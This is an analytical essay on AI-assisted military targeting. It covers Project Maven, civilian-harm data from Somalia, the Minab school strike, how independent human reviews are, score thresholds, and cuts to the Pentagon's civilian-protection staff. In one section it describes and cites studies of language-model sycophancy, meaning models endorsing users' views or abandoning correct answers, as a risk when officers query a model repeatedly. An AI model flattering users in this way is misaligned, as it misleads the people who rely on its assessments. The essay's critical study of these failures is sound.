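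The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this, because the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, as The War Horse describes.

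The longer record also suggests that strike numbers follow policy. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes under Obama, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Strikes fell sharply under Biden while Maven was still growing, so Maven was probably not the main cause.

The counts are open to dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks, although its internal documents tracked allegations of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the data collector changed in the middle of the "after" period. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths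 since 2007 from declared or likely US actions. That is fewer than the 104 in the new comparison, which covers only four years, presumably because the comparison also includes strikes that are harder to attribute.

The largest gap in the data is that the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Shabibi therefore concludes only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, but the data cannot rule out a benefit, because looser rules could have hidden one.

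### The case for speed

Slow decisions can also get people killed. A crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, and software that ranks incoming threats may save their lives. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said that AI lets leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Destroying a missile launcher sooner gives it less time to fire, and the war may be shorter if the enemy has no time to repair or replace what it loses.

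Fleeting targets are another reason for speed. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, American surveillance concentrated on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Soldiers were close by, so the commander had good reason to want the warning and little time to act on it.

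Barakat, a survivor, said the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the detection was useful and correctly located a vehicle, but it gave the commander no information about who was inside. Faster detection meant the commander had to decide sooner, but finding out who was inside would still have taken just as long.

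The last argument is that AI can give analysts more time for judgement. The first director of Project Maven described analysts spending nearly all their time collecting material, which software could do for them. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. At the depot, it might compare today's picture with last week's and flag the tents in the yard.

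Suppose a team spends 60 minutes gathering material on each target and 20 minutes judging it. It completes six targets in an eight-hour day. If software cuts the gathering to four minutes, the team can still do six targets and spend 76 minutes judging each one, or it can keep to 20 minutes of judgement and do 20 targets. Commanders choose how to use the time saved, and they may also choose to cut the team.

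### Where the saved time goes

An armed force could check whether the time its software saves goes to judgement by recording how long reviewers spend on each target. If it does, minutes per target should rise after the software arrives and hold steady on days when the queue is long, and reviewers should spend longer on a warehouse in a town than on a radar in the desert. Review times alone would prove little, because an analyst can look at a score for an hour without learning what is in the building. The force would also need to check that long reviews sometimes end in a refusal and that reviewers catch more planted errors than they did before.

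A further test would be to compare civilian harm per strike with and without AI, for similar targets and under the same rules of engagement, but the Somalia data do not allow this comparison. Feldstein called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified the intended targets. At the same hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved.

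The US military may not currently have records of which strikes used AI. An American strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. But Airwars (2026) reported that when journalists asked about AI use in specific strikes, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing". In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm and had lost or reassigned some of the staff who work on it.

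The little evidence available suggests that armed forces have used the saved time for other things. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, the official who spoke about the 2024 strikes said the military was using computer vision to identify possible threats and had had "more opportunities to target" in the previous two or three months. She did not say that computer vision had led to those opportunities. The Israeli officer who valued Lavender said it saved manpower, and the 18th Airborne Corps likewise presented its exercise results as a saving in staff. An exercise that gave the same software and the same targets to ten times as many people could show how much the extra attention to each target helps.

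## Independent checking and the Minab school strike

A second check helps only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. Ten times as many reviewers would catch few extra mistakes if they all consulted the same file. Two checks are strictly independent if learning that one missed an error makes it no more likely that the other missed it too.

Suppose a target file describes a warehouse as an ammunition depot when it holds flour. Five people review the file, and each misses such errors one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all five miss the error once in 100,000 cases. If all five rely on the same outdated record, they all miss it once in ten cases, as often as a single reviewer would.

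Real headquarters probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the reviewers share a fifth of their misses because, in 2 cases out of 100, the error is in a record that they all trust. Their other misses are independent and almost never coincide, so all five miss the error in about 1 case in 50. The table gives the chance that every reviewer misses the error.

| Reviewers | Independent misses | A fifth of misses shared | All misses shared |
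|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

Two fully independent reviewers catch more errors than any number of reviewers who share a fifth of their misses. An armed force that already has a few reviewers would therefore gain more from a new source of evidence than from another reviewer. Five officers in separate buildings can all depend on the same record, while one analyst who reads that record and then asks an informant has made two fairly independent checks.

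Armed forces had this problem long before AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners did not check the building themselves. They assumed that the CIA had verified the site, as The New York Times (2026) reported after a similar mistake in Iran.

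### The school and its entry in the database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry it began in March, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials speaking anonymously. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, carried by the Los Angeles Times, that draws on officials directly involved in the inquiry. The evidence that reviewers were confident in the target and that staff relied too much on Maven comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Other outlets have separately reported much of the site's history.

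The building was originally part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The New York Times, it was still labeled as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, passed the data to US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. The agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. The DIA's central target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and an automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An entry could therefore remain out of date after a building's use changed.

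Iran fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the watchtowers beside it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted the walls blue and pink and marked a sports field on the asphalt. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website. The school appeared in Iranian business listings too, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Anyone who consulted these sources could have found the mistake without secret intelligence.

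In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database. Accounts differ on how much the analyst had understood. Bloomberg describes remarks about modifications to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*). In either case, the information did not reach the people developing targets.

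Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised concerns. Repeated reviews add little assurance if each reviewer compares the entry with the same old evidence, even though they make the file look well tested. No public account establishes what these reviewers looked at.

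Old pictures may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence had gone up and a commercial satellite had photographed the painted walls and football pitch. Someone who examined good images from that year should have been able to see signs of a school. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or the military label led people to overlook them.

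### The review before the strike

In the last days of February, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of this work in several minutes. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list, and the Minab site emerged from this process as a recommended target for the first day.

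Saving that time may have removed an informal check. Someone who spends hours assembling a list by hand might notice an odd entry, even if finding errors is not their job. There is no public evidence of how often that happened before Maven.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the reason was "expediency". The warnings included alerts built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

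An alert about an entry's age is a fairly independent check because it does not depend on whether the entry is correct, so it can draw attention to a mistake that every reader of the entry would miss. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts worked, but commanders overrode them. Independent evidence does not prevent an error if the people who receive it can set it aside to save time.

At least four other checks could have used different evidence:

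- **Vetting.** US doctrine makes this check of the underlying intelligence optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom requested it.
- **Image comparison.** Computer vision can compare new satellite pictures with old ones. Albergotti writes that reviewers would normally request this if they noticed something odd, and that it is unclear whether they did.
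- **Civilian-harm review.** Specialists can map the civilian surroundings of a target. Centcom's team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site.
- **No-strike lists.** The Pentagon keeps lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former official told the Associated Press that staff knew these were out of date.

The image comparison had a weakness, because someone first had to notice an anomaly. Reviewers who relied on the old record most needed the comparison, but they had little reason to suspect an anomaly and so were the least likely to request it.

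Confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of the review, according to The New Indian Express, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting. Reviewers may have treated earlier approvals as evidence. Suppose one file in 20 is wrong, each reviewer misses a mistake one time in ten, and nobody rejects a correct file. After five independent approvals, the chance that the file is wrong is about one in two million. If all five relied on the same record, the chance is about one in 190, the same as after one approval. A commander who sees five approvals cannot tell these two cases apart without knowing what each person checked.

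### The strike, the toll and the inquiry

News of the bombing of Tehran reached the school that morning, and staff began calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A teacher who survived remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and a second less than a minute later. Bloomberg also reports two missiles, both Tomahawks, although an Iranian education official counted three attacks.

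Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In April, the Minab prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including an unborn child, replacing an earlier figure of 168. Other reports citing Iranian officials or state media have put the toll higher, some at 175 or more and others at 168 children and 14 adults. The figures of 156 and 157 deserve more weight because they come from identifying individual victims.

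Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces probably responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A general from outside Centcom then led a fuller investigation and submitted his findings to Centcom in April. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a noteworthy strike. CNN's sources considered this unprecedented. A US official replied that the general's inquiry was meant to replace that review, because the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved.

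The official had a point, because the DIA had supplied the outdated classification and would have been examining its own work. But the general's report went to Centcom, which had planned the strike and could hold up publication. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It remains unpublished. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime and concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

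### People, data or software

Early reporting pointed to people and old data as the cause. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists were at fault. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

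Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. That is plausible for software set up to search the web for every target. There is no sign that Maven did this for the Minab site, so the argument applies to a system the military could have had.

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. Officials involved in the inquiry said some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in target files. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data,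 but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

These accounts are compatible. Old data explains how the school got on the list, and misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why it stayed there. Palantir can be right about its contractual duties even if staff believed the software was checking the files. In that case, the staff would have made an error of omission.

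Both sides also have reasons to shift blame. Palantir has contracts to protect, and officials who emphasise the software may draw attention away from the commanders who approved the target. Bloomberg's report does not establish how many people expected Maven to find errors, or which checks they skipped as a result. Records of what each reviewer opened before approving the file would help to answer these questions.

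CNN's reporting complicates the claim about trust. If the target-development platform displayed alerts about old intelligence, staff could reasonably expect software to flag it. Perhaps the alerts were in a different system, or reached senior commanders but not lower-level staff. If staff did see the alerts in Maven, the main failure was the decision to ignore them.

People were in the loop at every stage. But the analyst who noticed the changes had no part in the February approval, and the people who approved the target apparently never saw the analyst's note. Later reviewers carried forward a judgement, made years earlier, that the building was military. If commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead, they still made a decision of their own, because they had a reason to judge differently and could have ordered a new image or postponed that target.

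The case cannot establish whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate. The public does not know how many of the other targets hit that day were also mistakes, or how many errors a list prepared without Maven would have contained. The mistake at the school came to light because so many children died. A strike on an abandoned barracks might never have led to an inquiry, and a mistake that Maven had helped someone catch would not have led to one either. The Belgrade bombing also shows that people working without AI can bomb the wrong building because of an old record.

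### Tools that look for reasons to reject a target

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they have caught or how often they raise false alarms.

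A tool like this would search for evidence that a building is not a target, whereas most targeting software searches for evidence that it is. For the Minab site, the tool could have reported the age of the entry, compared a recent satellite picture with an old one, and looked for the address on public maps and websites. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies.

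Such checks could take little time. Suppose 20 files in a list of 1,000 are wrong. The tool flags 16 of them and mistakenly flags 49 of the 980 correct files. Staff then re-examine 65 files, which takes about 22 team-hours at 20 minutes per file, compared with 333 for the whole list.

The tool can help even if it misses more errors than the reviewers do. If reviewers miss one error in ten and the tool misses one in five, together they will miss one in 50, provided that their misses are independent and the reviewers work as carefully as before. But if the reviewers stop looking because they trust the tool, one error in five will get through, twice as many as without it. Staff who expected Maven to find inconsistencies may already have relied on it in this way, even though it did not check for them.

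Independence also depends on where the tool searches. Software that rereads only the documents behind a target can find contradictions between them but will miss any fact they all leave out. The 2019 note was in a separate system, and at least one other intelligence database has never had a link to the target database either. A tool that could search these systems and the public web would be much more likely to find what the reviewers missed. It should list what it searched, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for a clean result.

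Public information can be wrong too, and an enemy who knew about the tool could advertise an ammunition depot as a school. A flag should therefore prompt a new investigation instead of permanently removing the site from the target list. In some cases the investigation will delay a strike on a real depot, which is harmful if the depot's shells are reaching the front.

An armed force should not rely on the tool's own estimate of its accuracy. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90 percent. A better test would use sites whose history is known, including former bases that are now schools or clinics. Testers should count the errors that the tool and the reviewers each catch, and also the errors they both miss, to measure how independent the checks are.

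Commanders could still ignore the flags, as they reportedly ignored the alerts before Minab. To make that harder, a force could bar strikes on any flagged target until a named officer clears it using evidence newer than the disputed entry, such as a satellite picture taken that week.

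## Political and self-interested pressure on those who decide

An officer deciding whether to approve a flagged target can order a new satellite picture and wait, or find a reason to approve the target tonight. The evidence is the same either way, but the officer also knows what superiors want and the consequences a delay could have. The table lists six sources of pressure, with an invented example of how each affects the decision about the warehouse that may hold ammunition or flour.

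| Who | What they want | What could happen at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | A visible result by a certain date | Staff close the file before the new picture arrives |
| Commanders | High output, because superiors count targets | They approve the warehouse to fill tonight's list |
| Junior officers | To avoid blame | They pass on a file they doubt |
| Intelligence agencies | Budgets and influence | They play down errors in their own database |
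| Firms | Sales and renewed contracts | They advertise the depots found and leave out the flour stores |
| States | To keep up with a rival | They buy the software before testing it on flour stores |

Some political pressure is legitimate. Elected leaders are supposed to set the aims of a war, and a government may decide that destroying a depot justifies more risk this week than it did last week. But pressure undermines human control when it changes how people answer a factual question, such as what the depot contains, or stops them from asking it.

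### Iraq's weapons, 2002–2003

Decision-makers can face this kind of pressure with or without software. In 2002 the US government was publicly arguing for invading Iraq, largely on the ground that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. That September, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. An estimate usually takes months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

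Part of the nuclear case against Iraq rested on aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the specialists turned out to be right. The intelligence estimate recorded this dissent, but the public version left out many of the caveats.

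The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom".

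Three Democrats on the Senate committee saw more pressure than their colleagues did. They cited the CIA's ombudsman, who said the "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told the committee that when staff complained to him about repeated questions, he advised them to stop answering if there was no new information. Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East during this period, similarly wrote in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) that officials kept sending analysts back to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, including in material they had already examined.

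These accounts are compatible if nobody ordered an analyst to change a conclusion but everyone knew which conclusion was welcome. Many analysts sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons, as did governments that opposed the war, so pressure was probably not the main cause of the error. But people had less reason to test a belief that suited their leaders.

Political and self-interested pressure can affect how people use AI tools in four ways. They can adjust a tool's aims and thresholds, ask it again until the answer suits them, follow its advice only when they like it, or cite it afterwards to excuse a decision.

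### Choosing the threshold

Suppose software scores 200 warehouses, and the scores are honest: of the sites scored 0.9, nine in ten really are ammunition depots.

| Score | Sites | Depots | Other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 44 | 36 |

If the commander sets the threshold at 0.8, the force attacks 60 sites, six of which are not depots. If the commander sets it at 0.5, the force attacks all 200 sites, 60 of which are not depots. Lowering the threshold makes the list a little over three times as long and produces ten times as many mistakes, even though nobody has changed the software or the data.

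The right threshold for attacking depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the commander considers bombing a flour store *c* times as bad as leaving a depot intact, and the chance that a site is a depot is *p*. The expected loss is *c*(1 − *p*) from attacking and *p* from holding back, so the commander should attack only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 0.8 if bombing a flour store is four times as bad as leaving a depot intact, and 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad.

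Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 is therefore equivalent to deciding that a flour store, and anyone inside it, matters a quarter as much as before. A commander who picks whichever threshold produces 200 targets can do this without thinking about flour stores. Israeli officers described commanders lengthening Lavender's list by lowering its threshold, though it is unclear from their accounts how the commanders chose the numbers.

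Choosing the tool's aims offers the same opportunity. If staff set the tool to maximise the number of depots destroyed per day, it will rank a small depot that one bomb can destroy above a large one that needs a week of surveillance, even if the large one supplies most of the guns.

### Asking until the answer suits

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an officer asks one whether a file justifies attacking a warehouse, and each run has a 20 percent chance of supporting an attack. If the officer runs the question five times independently, the chance of getting at least one supporting answer is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten runs, it is about 89 percent.

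Real runs may not be independent. If they always gave the same answer, the chance of getting a supporting answer from five runs would stay at 20 percent, the same as from one. But an officer can also reword the question, leave out an awkward document or try another model, all of which can raise that chance.

How much evidence a supporting answer provides depends on what the commander knows about the other runs. Suppose that, before any runs, the warehouse is equally likely to be a depot or a flour store. A run supports an attack 60 percent of the time if the warehouse is a depot and 20 percent if it is a flour store.

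| What happened | Chance that it is a depot |
|---|---|
| The officer ran the model once, and it supported an attack | 75% |
| The officer ran it five times and reports only that at least one run supported an attack | 60% |
| The officer ran it five times and reports that exactly one did | 16% |

A commander who receives one favourable answer and assumes it was the only one will put the chance at 75 percent. If the officer actually got that answer once in five tries, the evidence points the other way. (Even these figures are generous to the model, because they treat each run as new evidence when all five used the same file.)

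Asking again is sensible when a new picture has arrived or the first question was unclear. In other cases, Tenet's advice to his staff to give no new answer without new information is a reasonable rule. Analysts could complain to him about repeated questions, which a model cannot do, but a model can keep a complete log. An armed force could therefore fix the number of runs in advance and require staff to report all the results.

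How the officer phrases the question can also affect the answer, because language models tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses tests for three forms of it: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, repeating the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how 11 models responded to people seeking personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also took the writer's side in 51 percent of 2,000 forum posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

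In one of the two experiments that followed, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or one more inclined to disagree. Those who used the agreeable model rated themselves as about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers more highly, though those answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

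Those rates do not carry over to targeting, because the study tested 2025 models on personal quarrels, while a question about what a warehouse contains has a correct answer. But there is some reason to expect a similar tendency, because developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people like answers that agree with them. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis of about 15,000 such comparisons in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percent.

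Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each user's claim is valid before grading the model's response. An armed force could test its tools similarly by submitting the same file twice, once from an officer who expects a depot and once from one who expects a flour store. The model's assessment should be the same both times.

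### Following only welcome advice

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes or wants, and ignoring it otherwise. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 citizens, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. They followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. There was no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

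A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after an unexpected result. The experiments therefore support selective adherence among citizens but leave open whether it occurs among officials. They also tested the influence of stereotypes, not career interests or orders, so they are only indirect evidence about a commander who wants more targets.

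Even an accurate tool can do harm when a commander accepts its suggestions of new targets but ignores its doubts about targets already chosen. Suppose 50 of 100 buildings are depots. The commander correctly classifies 80 percent of the depots and 80 percent of the other buildings, the tool correctly classifies 90 percent of each, and their mistakes are unrelated. A commander who uses the tool this way attacks every building that either of them identifies as a depot.

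| Method | Depots attacked | Other buildings attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Commander alone | 40 | 10 |
| Tool alone | 45 | 5 |
| Attack if either identifies a depot | 49 | 14 |

With the tool, the commander judges 85 buildings correctly instead of 80, and could honestly report that the tool improved accuracy. But the force bombs four more buildings that are not depots than it would have without the tool.

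Selective use can also favour restraint. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were especially reluctant to follow the system when a strike would cause high collateral damage. An armed force could check whether its commanders lean towards striking or restraint by comparing how often they overrule recommendations to strike with how often they overrule recommendations not to.

### The tool as an excuse

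*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that officials may follow a computer's advice in order to minimise their own responsibility. But *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable for a decision examined it more thoroughly. Fear of blame can therefore lead an officer either to check the tool's advice or to follow it for protection, depending on what superiors punish.

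Suppose the tool recommends attacking a warehouse, but an officer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it holds flour. The officer expects superiors to blame someone three times as heavily for overruling a correct recommendation as for following a wrong one. The expected blame is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for refusing and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for approving. Approving is safer for the officer's career, even though the officer believes the target is probably wrong.

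Officers seem likely to face more blame for wrongly rejecting an AI system's recommendation than for wrongly following one. If an officer takes a recommended warehouse off the target list and shells stored there kill soldiers the next day, people will ask who removed it. If the officer approves the strike and the warehouse turns out to have held flour, the officer can reply that the system had rated it highly and that several colleagues had agreed. An armed force could reduce this incentive to follow recommendations by investigating wrongly followed ones as strictly as wrongly rejected ones, but it would first need to record which strikes involved a recommendation.

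### Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff

Some staff are employed partly to resist such pressures. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, after a missile strike in Kabul had killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. According to ProPublica, about 200 people were assigned to the work, including some 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The plan included training on cognitive bias and red teams, which look for alternatives to a proposed action and try to keep forces from misidentifying targets.

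The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the programme had been behind schedule even before the cuts, because of slow hiring and poor direction from its steering committee. Still, in February 2025 seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete and the other four partly complete. That month the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist.

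By April 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had announced no decision on the proposals, but the commands had not waited for one. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to commit resources to a programme that might change. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors, and the steering committee stopped meeting. As with the Iraq intelligence, people could tell what their leaders favoured without a formal order.

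The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report obtained by The Intercept for *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The centre was also developing an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to assess civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. At that rate, nine people could produce as many assessments as 300 people working without it. A current defence official said related work on Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

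Those figures measure speed, and the article gives no evidence on accuracy. An assessment also protects people only if a commander acts on it. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, said the centre's work now has little or no influence on operations and that the department keeps it open mainly to claim compliance with the law. Bryant lost his position in the cuts and may be biased against the department, but a current official endorsed his criticism.

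The department gave brief written reasons. In a memo of December 2025, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, called it prudent to ensure that the centre and related policy "reflect the current leadership's priorities and direction". He argued that the department was obeying the law because it had appointed the required senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general disagreed, because the law also requires that official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it, and gives the centre specific tasks.

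The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, also said the department already complied with the law, and asked the inspector general to delete several criticisms of how the programme was run. Yet during the same inquiry, Joint Staff and command officials warned that the cuts increased the risk of civilian casualties, failed strikes and prolonged conflicts.

Critics of the programme make a better argument than the one in Colby's memo. According to ProPublica, they say that the laws of war and targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. If the extra staff only repeated existing checks using the same evidence, removing them would make little difference. But red teams and civilian mapping were meant to provide a different view of the target, and Central Command's civilian-harm team did not review the Minab strike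 beforehand. Former staff acknowledge that nobody can know whether a full programme would have prevented the strike.

The new inspector general's independence is also disputed. Just Security reports concerns about past ties to the Trump administration, and The Intercept (2026) quotes the centre's former chief of harm assessments calling the review a "whitewash". If either complaint is justified, the review probably understates the damage.

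### What the public will accept

Voters could in principle push back against such decisions. In January 2026, the month before the Iran war began, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

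That last use had the least support in every country, but its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People were more accepting of AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack.

The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the autonomous system but was barely associated with support across all six uses.

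People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. One explanation they offer is a security dilemma, in which people who fear a powerful technology may want their own side to have it if they expect rivals to have it. Another is that these people regard AI as important. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

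Governments also respond to rivals. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force with workflows redesigned around AI. Suppliers have limited power to resist because a firm that seeks restrictions can lose the government as a customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

The survey did not ask whether the person approving a target had 20 seconds or a week to decide. If people object mainly to the absence of a human, a government can satisfy most of them by keeping someone in the loop, however little that person knows. Public opinion may therefore do more to keep a human in the process than to make that person's control meaningful.

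### Would a machine be less self-interested?

Automating military decisions might seem to reduce the influence of human interests on them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers in some situations. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while there is doubt. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge. Arkin thought a robot could also avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which he believed had contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

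He compared robots with real soldiers, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines surveyed agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. About a tenth reported mistreating civilians, and only 40 percent of marines and 55 percent of soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

The argument that machines may decide better because they feel no fear also extends to ambition, since software has no career at stake. It is most convincing where the danger comes from a frightened person deciding whether to fire. A robot at a checkpoint can let a suspicious car come closer, and if that is a mistake, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

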